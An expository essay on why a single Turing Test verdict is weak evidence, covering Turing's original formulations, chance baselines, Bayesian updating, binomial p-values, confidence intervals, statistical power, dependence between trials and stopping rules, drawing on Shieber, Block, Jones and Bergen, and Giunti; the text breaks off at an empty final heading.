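# Why one Turing Test verdict says little about AI competence, and how repeated trials and chance baselines help

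## Turing's imitation game and its rules

In the Turing Test, a human judge holds a conversation by text and tries to tell a machine from a human being. A machine does well when judges take it for a person. The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed the test in 1950 and called it the imitation game. He described measuring how often judges answered correctly over many conversations, though people often speak of "passing the Turing Test" as if it were a single event.

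### The party game and the machine

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) began by asking whether machines can think, but almost immediately replaced that question with a party game. He wrote that answering the original question from the ordinary meanings of "machine" and "think" would amount to taking an opinion poll, which he thought absurd.

The imitation game has three players. Player A is a man, player B is a woman, and player C, the interrogator, can be either. C sits apart from the other two, knows them only as X and Y, and must say at the end which is the man and which is the woman. A tries to make C answer wrongly, while B tries to help C answer correctly. A and B type their answers, ideally by teleprinter, so that C can't identify them by voice. If C asks X about the length of his or her hair, and X is the man, he might reply that it is shingled and that the longest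 strands are about nine inches. The woman can do little better than tell the truth. She can insist that she is the woman and that C should ignore the other player, but the man can say the same.

Turing then gave the man's part to a machine. He replaced the question "Can machines think?" with whether the interrogator would "decide wrongly as often" in this game as in the game between a man and a woman. Answering that means comparing two frequencies, but a single game yields only one right or wrong answer. Even as first stated, the test therefore requires a series of games with the machine and another with the man.

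Turing's wording leaves some doubt about whom the machine should imitate. On a literal reading, the machine now competes with a woman and pretends to be one. Yet a few pages later Turing has a man play B, and he assumes throughout that the machine's best strategy is to answer as a man naturally would. Most later writers drop the gender element. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Turing Test*, for example, describes a game with one person and one machine, in which the interrogator must say which is which. In this three-player test, the judge (Turing's "interrogator") questions both witnesses and knows that exactly one of them is a machine. The machine tries to mislead the judge, while the human tries to help.

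The judge may raise any subject. Turing's sample questions include a request for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, an addition problem and a chess problem. But the judge cannot see, touch or hear the witnesses, or make them prove any strength or heroism they boast of. Turing wanted to draw a fairly sharp line between a person's physical and intellectual capacities, and he saw no point in failing a machine for its appearance.

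### The forecast of 1950

Turing expected readers to ask why he did not try the experiment straight away, since digital computers already existed. He granted that it would be easy to use a number of interrogators and have "statistics compiled" on how often they made the right identification. He declined because he was asking about imaginable computers, and the machines of 1950 could not settle that question. Still, the remark shows that he thought of the experiment as a tally over several interrogators.

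In his best-known sentence on the subject, Turing predicted that in about fifty years people would be able to program computers with a storage capacity of about 10<sup>9</sup> binary digits to play so well that "an average interrogator" would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning. Some commentators have reported this backwards, as a claim that machines would fool the interrogator 70 per cent of the time. Turing's figure means that the machine would succeed in at least three games out of ten.

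Turing gave the figure as part of a prediction, not as a rule of the game. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the percentage, the length of the conversation and the number of exchanges can all be adjusted in the test itself, and that Turing fixed them only for his prediction. Whether a machine should need 30 per cent, 50 per cent or the score of a real person to pass is still disputed. Turing also never specified a number of trials, though the encyclopedia notes that decent evidence for a chance of "no more than 70 per cent" would take a reasonably large number of them.

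The "average interrogator" is usually understood to be someone without special training, neither a computer scientist nor a psychologist. Kabbach (2025), in *Normality and the Turing Test*, proposes a second, compatible reading. Turing wrote of one average interrogator, in the singular, and Kabbach takes this to mean a mathematical abstraction, the mean of many people's judgements, a kind of average that experimental psychologists compute routinely. On that reading, no living person is the average interrogator, and no one person's verdict could decide the matter. The grammatical evidence is thin, since English speakers say "an average voter" to mean a typical one. But the conclusion hardly depends on it, because nobody can observe a 70 per cent chance in one conversation. The philosopher James Moor, whom Kabbach quotes, made the point explicit in 1976 by restating Turing's question as one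 about averages: after so many minutes or questions, is the interrogator's probability of picking out the machine significantly greater than 50 per cent?

### The jury of 1952

Turing returned to the test in *Can automatic calculating machines be said to think?*, a radio discussion with the mathematician Max Newman, the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson and the philosopher Richard Braithwaite. The BBC's Third Programme broadcast it on 14 January 1952 and again on 23 January. The BBC estimated that about 100,000 people listened, according to the philosopher Diane Proudfoot's IEEE Spectrum article, *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*.

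Under the changed rules, a jury questions a machine in a distant room and receives typewritten answers. The machine pretends to be a man, and to pass it must fool "a considerable proportion" of the jury, whose members should not be experts on machines. Braithwaite asked whether the questions had to be sums or whether he could ask the machine what it had had for breakfast, and Turing said the jurors could ask anything. They can also make assertions, as a barrister would, such as telling the machine that it is only pretending to be a man. The machine may use tricks, such as waiting a little before it answers or making spelling mistakes.

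This version of the test has no player B, so the jury questions one witness at a time. In the three-player test, a judge knows that one of the two witnesses is a machine and has to compare them, because accusing one clears the other. A jury that has only one witness and knows the organisers have brought a machine can answer "machine" every time and be right, without considering anything the witness says. Turing therefore said that each jury had better judge "quite a number of times", and that the witness should sometimes really be a man, to keep jurors from saying "It must be a machine" every time without proper thought.

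The computer scientist Stuart Shieber discusses this passage in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007). He treats the real man among the witnesses of 1952 and the human competitor of 1950 as two ways to make the forced choice a real one. He also cites the passage and the 70 per cent forecast as evidence that Turing thought of the test as statistical and wanted it run more than once. A session with only one witness cannot mix men and machines, so this safeguard against lazy juries also requires repetition.

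The 1952 format is an ancestor of what researchers now call the two-player test, in which one judge questions one witness and says whether it is human or machine. Turing had already mentioned something like it in 1950. He wrote that the game without player B is commonly used as the viva voce, an oral examination to find out whether a candidate understands a subject or has learnt it "parrot fashion". In his example, an examiner asks a witness who has written a sonnet whether "a spring day" would do as well as the summer's day in its first line, and the witness replies that it wouldn't scan.

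Jones and Bergen (2024) ran a modern version of the game in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*. They recruited 500 people online and randomly assigned them to five groups. One group served as human witnesses and was told to persuade the judge that they were human. The other four groups were judges, and each group questioned one kind of witness: a person, the language models GPT-4 or GPT-3.5, or ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s. Judge and witness exchanged messages for up to five minutes in an interface that looked like an ordinary messaging app. The judge then decided whether the witness was human or AI, rated their confidence, and gave a reason.

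Each participant played a single round, so this design repeats the test only across judges. In 1952, Turing wanted each jury to sit many times as well. Kabbach counts both kinds of repetition as part of the test. Many conversations with one judge even out chance differences between conversations, and using many judges evens out their individual quirks.

Researchers may prefer the two-player game because it is easier to run. Jones and Bergen add that it removes a complication, since the machine's result in a three-player game depends partly on how human the other witness seems. But with only one witness, the judge has no direct comparison and must rely on their own idea of how people write. Judges may also have little idea how likely they are to meet a machine. In *ChatGPT-4 in the Turing Test*, Giunti (2025) defends both formats as valid, each with its own consequences for method. That seems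 right, as long as nobody compares figures from the two formats as though they measured the same thing.

### Counting verdicts

A trial is one complete run of the test and ends in one verdict, the judge's answer. Suppose ten judges each play one three-player game against the same program. Six correctly identify the human, and four mistake the machine for the human. The machine's win rate is the share of trials in which the judge makes that mistake, here 40 per cent. In these terms, Turing forecast a win rate of at least 30 per cent.

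The chance baseline is the score expected from guessing without using the evidence. A judge who tosses a coin to choose between two witnesses will pick the machine half the time in the long run, so the baseline here is 50 per cent. In the three-player test, a machine that imitates people perfectly should score about 50 per cent, because the judge can do no better than guess. A chance-level score is therefore a good result for the machine, whereas in a school examination it means that the candidate knows nothing.

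Suppose the ten games are two-player games, with machines as witnesses in five and people in the other five. Only the five games with machines count towards the win rate, so two verdicts of "human" among them again make 40 per cent. The other five games show how often judges accept a real person. Including people also closes Turing's loophole. A jury that always says "machine" would get a perfect score against ten machines, but here it is right in only five of the ten games, the same as random guessing would achieve on average.

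The success rate expected from guessing depends on the number of possible answers. Turing's 1950 paper gives an example where it is not one half, in a passage where he worries about telepathy, for which he considered the statistical evidence overwhelming. An interrogator holds playing cards out of sight and asks each witness to name the suit. Over 400 cards, the telepathic man is right 130 times and the machine, which can only guess, perhaps 104 times. With four suits, a guesser should expect about 100. The concern about telepathy now looks dated, but the method is sound. The interrogator identifies the machine by comparing two long runs of answers, and could have learnt almost nothing from one card.

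It is less clear what a high win rate shows about ability. In Turing's viva voce example, consistently good answers under questioning are a sign that the witness understands the sonnet. In another example, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764, and the witness pauses for about 30 seconds before answering 105621. The correct total is 105721. Turing doesn't comment on the error there, but later in the paper he explains that a machine built for the game would make deliberate arithmetic mistakes to confuse the interrogator, since perfect accuracy would give it away. A machine might therefore earn the verdict "human" by showing that it understands a sonnet or by adding badly on purpose, and the verdict would be the same in both cases.

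## What a single verdict can show

A machine can win a game without imitating anyone. If the judge in a three-player game ignores the answers and tosses a coin, the machine has a 50 per cent chance of winning, however well or badly it imitates a person. This is the chance baseline. If one such verdict counted as a pass, a machine that gave no answers would pass about half of its single-game tests.

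A correct verdict is no more informative than a wrong one. A judge who tosses a coin will identify the human in about half of the games, regardless of the machine's faults. Someone who hears only the result of one game can't tell whether the judge noticed something or guessed.

In *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, Jones and Bergen (2023) ran a two-player test on a public website. With the most successful set of instructions, GPT-4 persuaded judges that it was human in about half of its games. They pointed out that random guessing could produce the same score, "for instance if a witness said nothing".

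### Silent machines

*Taking the Fifth Amendment in Turing's Imitation Game* (Warwick and Shah, 2016) includes some transcripts of real tests in which the machine stayed silent. In a three-player test at the Royal Society in June 2014, the chatbot Cleverbot sent only blank replies for five minutes, while the judge tried "good day", "silence is golden" and "shhh". Warwick and Shah suspect that most such silences came from a fault in the machine or the connection.

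Their judges could mark each witness as human, machine or "unsure", and the judge who met the silent Cleverbot chose "unsure". Warwick and Shah count that as a point for the machine, because the judge has not made the right identification. This rule also gave points to Brother Jerome, a chatbot tested at the University of Reading in 2008, which sent mostly blank lines in the transcripts Warwick and Shah print. Judges marked it "unsure" in four of its 12 tests, which is more than 30 per cent. Warwick and Shah say it would be churlish to claim that Brother Jerome had passed, but that a strict reading of Turing's forecast leads to that conclusion. They conclude that silence exposes a serious flaw in the test.

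The flaw seems to lie mostly in letting judges answer "unsure". Warwick and Shah know of no case in which a judge declared a silent machine human. The judge who was unsure about the silent Cleverbot had correctly recognised the other witness as a person, and the organisers had told all the judges that each pair contained one human and one machine. If the rules had forced a choice, this judge would presumably have named the other witness as the human, and Cleverbot would have lost. Silence helps a machine when the judge may abstain, or has given up and is guessing. It works better in a two-player game, where the judge has no second witness for comparison.

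### Judges with a fixed habit

In a two-player test, a judge may also ignore the evidence and answer "human" every time. That judge would pass every machine, and you couldn't detect the habit from one verdict. Even attentive judges differ in how trusting they are, so the same conversation may get different verdicts from different judges.

In the three-player test, the equivalent habit is favouring one side of the screen. Suppose the organisers always put the machine in the right-hand window. The same machine will then fail every time with a judge who always picks the left-hand window as the human, and pass every time with a judge who always picks the right. Keeping the arrangement secret doesn't prevent this, because a judge can favour one side without knowing who is there.

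Organisers can correct for a judge's preference for one window by tossing a coin before each game to decide which window the machine gets. A judge who always picks the left-hand window then scores 50 per cent in the long run. More generally, if a judge ignores the answers and picks the left with probability *p*, the machine wins with probability ½*p* + ½(1 − *p*), which is ½ whatever the value of *p*. Random placement doesn't make judges pay attention, but it ensures that every way of choosing without regard to the answers has the same expected score, so organisers know what score to expect from guessing.

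Shieber compares the Turing Test to an interactive proof, a procedure in theoretical computer science in which a "prover" tries to convince a "verifier" of a claim by answering her questions. Suppose the claim is that two very large networks of points and lines differ in structure, and the verifier can't check this herself. She secretly picks one of the two at random, redraws it with its points shuffled, and asks the prover which one it came from. If the networks differ, a prover who can tell them apart will answer correctly. If they have the same structure, the redrawn network matches both, so the prover can only guess and will be right half the time. A verifier who stops after one round therefore has an even chance of accepting a false claim, and she can reduce that chance only by playing more rounds.

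In a two-player test, organisers can toss a coin to decide whether the judge meets a person or a machine, but random matching can be hard to arrange. Jones and Bergen intended to match their participants at random, but their website supplied an AI when no other person was online. Some judges met several AIs in a row and came to expect them. The researchers removed 2,104 games in which the judge's last three opponents had all been AIs. That left 4,730 games, and the judge met a person in only 793 of them. A judge who answered "AI" every time would have been right in 83 per cent of the remaining games.

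The judges leaned towards "AI" and accepted real people as human in only 66 per cent of games. If a single verdict decided the test, real people would have failed it about a third of the time.

### How much one verdict should change an opinion

Most judges do pay some attention, so a single verdict usually provides some evidence. *ChatGPT-4 and Other LLMs in the Turing Test* (Giunti, 2026) offers a way to think about how much, by treating each game as a Bernoulli trial, a random event with two possible outcomes, like the toss of a coin that may be biased. Whether a machine passes depends on its probability of winning, which is estimated from the games. A machine with a low probability of winning will still win occasionally.

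A hypothetical example shows why one win is weak evidence that a program is a good imitator. Of 1,000 programs, 100 are good imitators that each fool 50 per cent of judges. The other 900 are crude chatbots that each fool 23 per cent, about what ELIZA managed in a controlled three-player experiment. If each program plays one game, about 50 good imitators fool their judge, but so do about 207 crude chatbots, because there are so many more of them. Only about 19 per cent of the 257 winners are good imitators.

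Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same answer for a single program. Before the game, the probability that the program is a good imitator is 10 per cent, or odds of 1 to 9. A good imitator is about 2.2 times as likely as a crude chatbot to fool the judge (0.50 / 0.23), so fooling one judge raises the odds to 2.2 to 9, a probability of about 19 per cent. That is nearly double the starting probability, but the program is still probably a crude chatbot.

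If the judge identifies the machine correctly, the probability that it is a good imitator falls only from 10 per cent to about 7 per cent, because even a good imitator is caught half the time. If the judge decides by tossing a coin, both kinds of program have the same chance of winning, so the probability should stay at 10 per cent.

The conclusion depends heavily on the starting figure. Someone who initially thought the two kinds equally likely would reach 68 per cent after one fooled judge. Two reasonable people can therefore watch the same game, agree about how informative it was, and still disagree about the machine. One success settles such a disagreement only when weak systems almost never succeed. That may be true of some difficult tasks, but it is not true of fooling one judge in a short chat.

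The judge's confidence might help in interpreting a verdict. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* reports that judges who took GPT-4 for a person were 73 per cent confident on average, and cites this as a sign that they were not guessing at random. That is a fair inference about the group, but a confident judge may have a poor reason. In the 2023 experiment, some judges thought ELIZA was "too bad" to be a current AI model. A judge who reasons like that isn't guessing at random and may be quite sure, but has judged the machine human because it was incompetent.

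### Reporting the one favourable verdict

Suppose the developers of the crude chatbot try it on five judges instead of one and, if it fools any of them, announce only that it fooled a human judge. Each judge has a 77 per cent chance of catching it, so the chance that all five do is 0.77<sup>5</sup>, or about 27 per cent. That gives the developers a 73 per cent chance of having at least one success to announce. With ten judges, the chance rises to 93 per cent.

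The announcement is true, but it is much weaker evidence than a fooled judge in a single game. With ten judges, a good imitator would almost certainly fool at least one, and the crude chatbot very probably would too. Learning only that at least one of the ten was fooled should therefore raise a reader's probability of a good imitator from 10 per cent to about 11 per cent. Readers who don't know about the other nine judges will mistake the announcement for the result of a single game, as in the earlier example, and raise the probability to 19 per cent.

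Critics can also choose which games to report, and they can usually find an embarrassing transcript. Even a perfect imitator loses half of its three-player games on average, so there is a 97 per cent chance that at least one of five judges will identify it.

Developers can also choose among versions of a machine. Jones and Bergen tested 45 AI witnesses, which differed in the underlying model, the written instructions it received (the prompt) and a setting that controls how random its replies are. Among the GPT-4 prompts whose results they list, success rates ranged from 6 to 50 per cent. The worst of these prompts fooled only one judge in 18 games, but a report of that one game could still have made a headline.

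The researchers published the weak results beside the strong one, and the best prompt's score came from 855 games, far too many for a short run of luck to explain it. Still, "GPT-4 fooled half the judges" would be a misleading summary, because it describes only one of many prompts. The researchers recommended that later studies name the systems and the criteria in advance and allow for the number of comparisons made.

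News coverage can favor successful programs without any intent to mislead. Journalists have much more reason to write about a program that fooled some judges than about the many that fooled none. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions three public events, in 1991, 2011 and 2014, at which programs did well, but says all three trials were too small to give strong grounds for any claim about how an average interrogator would do.

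### One performance and a general capacity

Even a complete and honest record of one conversation doesn't settle what it is evidence of. Shieber distinguishes two conceptions of intelligence that are easy to confuse. Under the "occasional conception", an agent is intelligent if it produces a sensible sequence of replies to a sequence of remarks or questions, so one good performance is enough. Under the "capacity conception", the agent must be able to reply sensibly to such sequences "whatever they may be", including those the judge never tried.

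Shieber rejects the occasional conception with a version of the story about monkeys and typewriters. A machine answers each question with random keystrokes. There is an astronomically small chance that these will spell out plausible replies and that the judge will take the machine for a person. Nobody would call the machine intelligent for that, so one sensible performance can't be sufficient. Longer or more frequent tests make the accident less likely, but Shieber thinks they don't fix the conception, because it would still count a machine that passed by luck as intelligent.

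Shieber admits that the occasional conception is a straw man. He knows of nobody who has held it, and he says explicitly that Turing did not. People who announce that a machine has passed after one good conversation probably don't hold it either. They assume that the conversation was typical, which is a claim about the machine's capacity, and one conversation is poor evidence for it.

Shieber takes the capacity conception from Ned Block, who argued in 1981 that even a general capacity is not enough for intelligence. Block imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply for every possible turn in every conversation of up to an hour. It could pass any test of that length by looking up its answers, and Block thought it plainly unintelligent. The table of replies would grow exponentially with the length of the conversation, so Block added a condition that excludes such machines, and Shieber restates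 that condition as a limit on storage. Block held that a Turing Test could not check the condition, because it concerns how the machine works inside. Shieber argues that the test can, given very weak assumptions about what is physically possible. Their dispute matters only once there is reason to believe that the machine has a general capacity.

Shieber uses a dartboard to explain how a sample can provide that reason. The board is black except for a red region of unknown size, and the darts land at random. If three of four darts hit the red, most of the board may be red, but a board that is exactly half red would produce three or more hits 31 per cent of the time. A hundred darts would give a much better estimate of the region's size.

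Here each dart is a conversation, and the red region contains the conversations the machine can handle. A single dart in the red shows that the region exists but gives very little information about its size. To estimate the size, the darts must also land all over the board, but judges don't choose their topics at random. Jones and Bergen found that small talk was the most common approach, while questions about the weather or the witness's day were among the least likely to lead to a correct verdict. A machine that passes after one chat about the weather has been tested on one of the topics it was most likely to handle.

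## How repeated trials turn verdicts into evidence

One verdict shifts the odds only a little, but the shifts from repeated trials multiply. The hypothetical program described earlier starts with a 10 per cent chance of being a good imitator rather than a crude chatbot. Each judge it fools multiplies the odds in its favour by about 2.17, and each judge who catches it multiplies them by about 0.65, which is a good imitator's chance of being caught divided by a crude chatbot's (0.50 / 0.77). If it fools half its judges, the probability that it is a good imitator rises from 10 per cent to 38 per cent after 10 games, 78 per cent after 20 and 99 per cent after 40.

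This calculation needs two rival descriptions of the program, each with a known success rate, and researchers seldom have them. They usually ask the simpler question of how easily judges could have produced these verdicts by guessing alone.

### The binomial formula

Suppose each judge in a series of games makes the right identification with probability *p*, and no verdict affects another. The probability that the first nine judges are right and the tenth is wrong is *p*<sup>9</sup> × (1 − *p*), because the probabilities of independent events multiply. The wrong verdict is equally likely to come in any of the ten games, so the probability of exactly nine correct verdicts in ten games is 10 × *p*<sup>9</sup> × (1 − *p*).

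For *k* correct verdicts in *n* games, the number of possible orders is *n*! / (*k*! (*n* − *k*)!), where *n*! means the product of all the whole numbers from 1 to *n*. This gives the binomial formula:

P(*k* correct in *n* games) = *n*! / (*k*! (*n* − *k*)!) × *p*<sup>*k*</sup> × (1 − *p*)<sup>*n* − *k*</sup>

When judges guess in a three-player test, the probability *p* of a correct verdict is one half, and all sequences of right and wrong verdicts are equally likely. Ten games have 1,024 possible sequences. Exactly five verdicts are correct in 252 of them, exactly nine in 10, and all ten in 1.

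### Nine out of ten

Restrepo Echavarría ran a series of this length, which Giunti examines in detail. Ten judges each questioned ChatGPT-4 and a person and gave one verdict, and nine identified the machine. Restrepo Echavarría concluded that ChatGPT-4 fails the Turing Test, and put the probability that guessing judges would produce this result at 0.98 per cent.

The figure of 0.98 per cent is 10 / 1,024, the probability that guessing judges give exactly nine correct verdicts in ten games. It is the wrong quantity, because any exact result becomes improbable when there are enough games. If judges guess in 10,000 games, the probability of exactly 5,000 correct verdicts is only 0.8 per cent, even though 5,000 is the most likely number.

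Statisticians instead use the p-value, which is the probability that guessing judges would produce a result at least as far from the expected one as the observed result. Ten correct verdicts would be stronger evidence against guessing than nine, so the calculation must include them too, which gives 11 / 1,024, or 1.07 per cent. A two-sided test also includes the results equally far from five in the other direction, with nine or ten judges wrong. Such results are also evidence against guessing, because being wrong that often suggests that the judges can tell the witnesses apart but have the labels reversed. The two-sided p-value is 22 / 1,024, or about 2.1 per cent, the figure Giunti obtains.

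Researchers can defend the one-sided p-value if they care only whether judges do better than chance and chose a one-sided test before seeing the results. Both the one-sided and two-sided p-values are above 1 per cent but below 5 per cent, the conventional threshold for statistical significance. Restrepo Echavarría's basic finding therefore still holds after the correction, but by a smaller margin. If one more judge had been wrong, the two-sided p-value would have been 10.9 per cent.

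The American Statistical Association's *The ASA Statement on p values* (2016) explains that a p-value describes the data in relation to a hypothesis and does not give the probability that the hypothesis is true. The 2.1 per cent is therefore not the probability that the judges were guessing. Suppose nine of the hypothetical program's ten judges catch it. The p-value is 2.1 per cent whatever a reader believed beforehand, but the probability that the program is a good imitator depends on that prior belief. A reader who began with a probability of 10 per cent should now hold about 0.5 per cent, while a reader who began with 50 per cent should hold about 4 per cent.

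### How wide the range stays

Even after rejecting guesswork, we still know little about how often judges identify the machine. A confidence interval gives the range of rates that the results don't rule out. For nine correct verdicts in ten, Giunti gives a 95 per cent interval from 0.56 to 0.99. ChatGPT-4's win rate could therefore be anywhere from about 1 per cent, which would make it hopeless, to 44 per cent, which would make it nearly as convincing as a person. The 95 per cent means that if many researchers ran such experiments and calculated intervals this way, at least 95 per cent of the intervals would contain the true rate. Giunti's 99 per cent interval runs from 0.49 to 0.99, which includes the 0.5 expected from guessing and so agrees with a two-sided p-value above 1 per cent.

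The interval also contains 70 per cent, the accuracy in Turing's forecast. If judges could identify ChatGPT-4 70 per cent of the time, they would still be right in at least nine of ten games in about 15 per cent of such experiments. These ten games therefore can't settle whether the machine had reached the level Turing predicted. They are evidence against the machine only if the standard is 50 per cent, and that standard is disputed.

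Restrepo Echavarría had reasonable evidence that these judges could tell ChatGPT-4 from a person, and the design was sound in one important respect, because ten different judges each gave one verdict. But Giunti is right that so few games can't support an unqualified claim that the machine fails. The games also tested ChatGPT-4 with only one prompt, and more games with that prompt would have shown only how well that prompt worked.

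Later results fit the ten games fairly well. Popular Science's *ChatGPT passed the Turing Test. Now what?* describes a larger three-player study in which judges took GPT-4o, a related model, for the human 21 per cent of the time, and GPT-4.5 73 per cent of the time. Judges were therefore right about GPT-4o 79 per cent of the time, which is well inside Giunti's range. But almost any accuracy above 56 per cent would also fall inside it, so the agreement is not very impressive.

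More games narrow the interval, but halving its width takes roughly four times as many. Ninety correct verdicts in 100 games would give an interval of about 82 to 95 per cent.

### How many games are enough

Ten games are even less useful when a machine seems to do well. Suppose seven judges in ten identify it. The two-sided p-value is 34 per cent, so the researchers can't rule out guessing. But the 95 per cent confidence interval for the judges' accuracy runs from about 35 to 93 per cent, so the result is also compatible with judges who are nearly always right. Someone may still announce that judges "could not distinguish" the machine from a person.

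Statistical power, which can be calculated before an experiment begins, is the probability that the experiment will detect a difference of a given size if that difference exists. In a ten-game experiment, judges must be right at least nine times, or at most once, to produce a two-sided p-value below 5 per cent. If their true accuracy is 70 per cent, that happens only 15 per cent of the time, so the experiment misses a real ability to spot the machine 85 per cent of the time. Even if their true accuracy is 90 per cent, the power is only 74 per cent.

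Researchers often aim for a power of 80 per cent. SAS's *The POWER Procedure*, part of the documentation for a statistics package, contains a formula for the number of games this takes. With a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level and 50 per cent as the comparison, it becomes approximately:

*N* = [(0.84 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)) + 1.96 × 0.5) / (*p* − 0.5)]<sup>2</sup>

Here *p* is the judges' true accuracy, 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent significance level, and 0.84 comes from the 80 per cent power. For an accuracy of 70 per cent, the numerator is about 1.37. Dividing by 0.2 and squaring gives 47 games.

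| Judges' true accuracy | Power of a ten-game test | Games needed for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 15% | about 47 |
| 60% | 5% | about 194 |
| 55% | 3% | about 780 |

The closer judges' accuracy is to the 50 per cent expected by chance, the more games it takes to show that they can tell the machine from a human. The required number depends on the inverse square of that difference, so a difference half as large requires about four times as many games. A few dozen games are enough for a crude chatbot, but an imitator that judges identify 55 per cent of the time requires hundreds.

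The formula approximates the binomial distribution with a normal curve. NIST's *Sample sizes required* makes the same simplification when it derives sample sizes for a factory's proportion of defective products. The approximation slightly overstates the power of small experiments. An exact calculation puts the power of 47 games at about 78 per cent, two percentage points below the formula's figure. This difference matters little when planning a test, because the true accuracy that goes into the formula is itself a guess.

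### Shieber's bound on lucky passes

In the interactive proof about two networks, a prover who guesses has a 1 in 2<sup>*k*</sup> chance of getting through *k* rounds without a mistake. That chance is 1 in 1,024 after ten rounds and about one in a million after 20.

A Turing Test can't simply require ten wins in a row, because even a perfect imitator wins only half of its three-player games and would fail 1,023 times out of 1,024. Shieber instead measures whether the machine's replies to a sequence of questions are sensible. He requires a high proportion of sensible replies rather than a perfect record, since people sometimes give odd replies too.

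In Shieber's example, a machine has a general capacity for conversation if it would reply sensibly to more than half of all possible sequences of questions. The judge picks *k* sequences at random, and the machine passes if it replies sensibly to more than three quarters of them. A false positive is a machine that passes without having the capacity.

A machine that lacks the capacity fails on at least half of all sequences, so the judge should expect at least *k*/2 failures in a sample of *k* sequences. To pass, the machine must have fewer than *k*/4, less than half the expected number. Shieber bounds the probability of this with a Chernoff bound, a standard limit on how often a count of independent events falls far from its expected value. If the expected number is μ, the probability of falling short of it by more than a fraction δ is less than *e*<sup>−μδ²/2</sup>, where *e* is about 2.718.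 With μ = *k*/2 and δ = ½, the probability of a false positive is less than *e*<sup>−*k*/16</sup>.

For 100 conversations the formula gives about 1 in 500, and for 1,000 it gives about 1 in 10<sup>27</sup>, both matching Shieber's figures. For 300, the formula gives about 1 in 140 million, but the paper prints 1 in 10<sup>10</sup> and adds that a test of all humanity should produce no false positives. At the formula's rate, testing eight billion incompetent subjects could produce nearly 60 false positives, and it would take 369 conversations to reach the printed figure.

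The slip doesn't hurt the argument, because the bound is far higher than the machine's actual chance of passing by luck. By the binomial formula, a machine that handles exactly half of all sequences has about a 1 in 10<sup>18</sup> chance of succeeding on at least 225 of 300. For at least 75 successes in 100, the exact probability is about 1 in 3.5 million, compared with a bound of 1 in 500. The bound is of little use for very short tests, since with ten conversations it shows only that the probability of a false positive is below 54 per cent.

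The choice of thresholds matters more. Shieber concedes that 50 per cent may be too low for a general capacity, suggests 80 per cent as an alternative, and allows that some intelligent people may manage only 85 per cent. A pass mark anywhere between the two thresholds still makes errors exponentially rare as conversations accumulate. The size of the gap changes only a constant in the exponent, but that constant greatly affects how many conversations are needed. With thresholds of 80 and 85 per cent and a pass mark of 82.5 per cent, the bound on the error rate reaches 1 in 500 only after about 4,000 conversations, instead of 100.

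### When verdicts are not independent

All of these formulas multiply probabilities, which is valid only if the trials are independent. Repeated games with the same judge may not be. Suppose ten judges play ten games each. If some are consistently sharp and others consistently gullible, we learn less about judges in general from these 100 verdicts than from 100 verdicts by different people. In the extreme case, where each judge gives the same kind of verdict every time, the 100 verdicts amount to only ten observations.

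A common correction for correlated verdicts divides the number of games by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of games per judge and ρ is the correlation between verdicts from the same judge. With ten games per judge and a correlation of 0.2, 100 games provide about as much information as 36 independent ones. Researchers can avoid this correlation by giving each judge only one game, or account for it by calculating a score for each judge and treating the judges as the sample.

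When each judge plays several games, the test against pure guessing is more reliable than the estimate of accuracy. If the machine is placed at random, a judge who ignores the answers has an even chance of being right in each game, whatever happened in earlier ones. Ten such judges playing ten games each therefore produce 100 independent verdicts. But once judges use the answers, their differing abilities affect the verdicts, and an ordinary confidence interval for accuracy will be too narrow for any claim about other judges.

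One can also count the same verdict twice. The judge in a three-player test labels two witnesses, but the second label follows from the first. Giunti therefore models the two outcomes as correlated in the three-player test and uncorrelated in the two-player test. Ten three-player games supply ten pieces of evidence, even though the judges label 20 witnesses.

Passing two Turing Tests may provide no evidence at all if the tests run at the same time. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block imagines a player called Jones who faces two chess grandmasters at once, playing second against one and first against the other. Jones copies each grandmaster's moves onto the other board, so the grandmasters are unwittingly playing each other. Shieber adapts this trick into a six-line program that takes two Turing Tests at once by forwarding each judge's messages to the other. Each judge talks to an intelligent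 person, the other judge, and learns nothing about the program.

Dependence can also help the judge. Shieber notes that judges who run repeated tests will naturally aim new questions at weaknesses they have already noticed, which can in theory expose a machine much faster than random questioning. The simple formulas then no longer describe the experiment.

### Questions that represent the whole range

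Shieber's bound also assumes that the judge samples uniformly from all possible sequences of questions, which no human judge could do. If judges mostly make small talk, many games give a precise estimate only of how the machine handles small talk.

The worst case is what Shieber calls the "cooked demo", in which the questioner keeps to subjects that the machine's programmers have prepared. The conversations look excellent to an outsider, but the questioner knows that they reveal nothing about the machine's general capacity, and repeating the demonstration 100 times wouldn't change that. Shieber concludes that you can only be sure a demonstration isn't cooked if you question the machine yourself. Taken literally, this would make published Turing Tests nearly worthless. A reviewer objected that readers of scientific papers can't repeat every experiment either, and Shieber accepts the comparison.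 Readers trust published results partly because false ones tend to fail when others try to replicate them.

### When to stop

Researchers should also set the number of games before they start. Suppose judges decide by tossing a coin, and a developer may play up to ten games, stopping as soon as the machine has fooled more than half of its judges so far. The developer has a 75 per cent chance of getting that majority at some point, possibly after the first game. If the developer can keep playing indefinitely, there is a 30 per cent chance that a crude chatbot that fools 23 per cent of judges will at some point have fooled a majority.

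Checking the p-value during the experiment causes the same problem. If the judges are guessing, an experimenter who checks a large experiment at five evenly spaced points and stops at the first p-value below 5 per cent has about a 14 per cent chance of wrongly rejecting the hypothesis that they are guessing. An experimenter who checks after every game and continues until the p-value falls below 5 per cent is certain to reject it eventually. Researchers can keep the option of stopping early if they plan the checks beforehand and set a stricter threshold for each.

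Some statisticians deny that the stopping rule matters. The odds calculation for the hypothetical program uses only the number of judges it fooled and the number who caught it, so the result is the same whether the developer planned ten games or stopped on a whim. This is a serious argument for reporting odds instead of p-values, but it works only if the developer reports every game and there are two definite hypotheses to compare. Most Turing Test announcements give a percentage and perhaps a p-value, and readers can't interpret either without knowing how the developer decided when to stop.

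### A machine that passes every time

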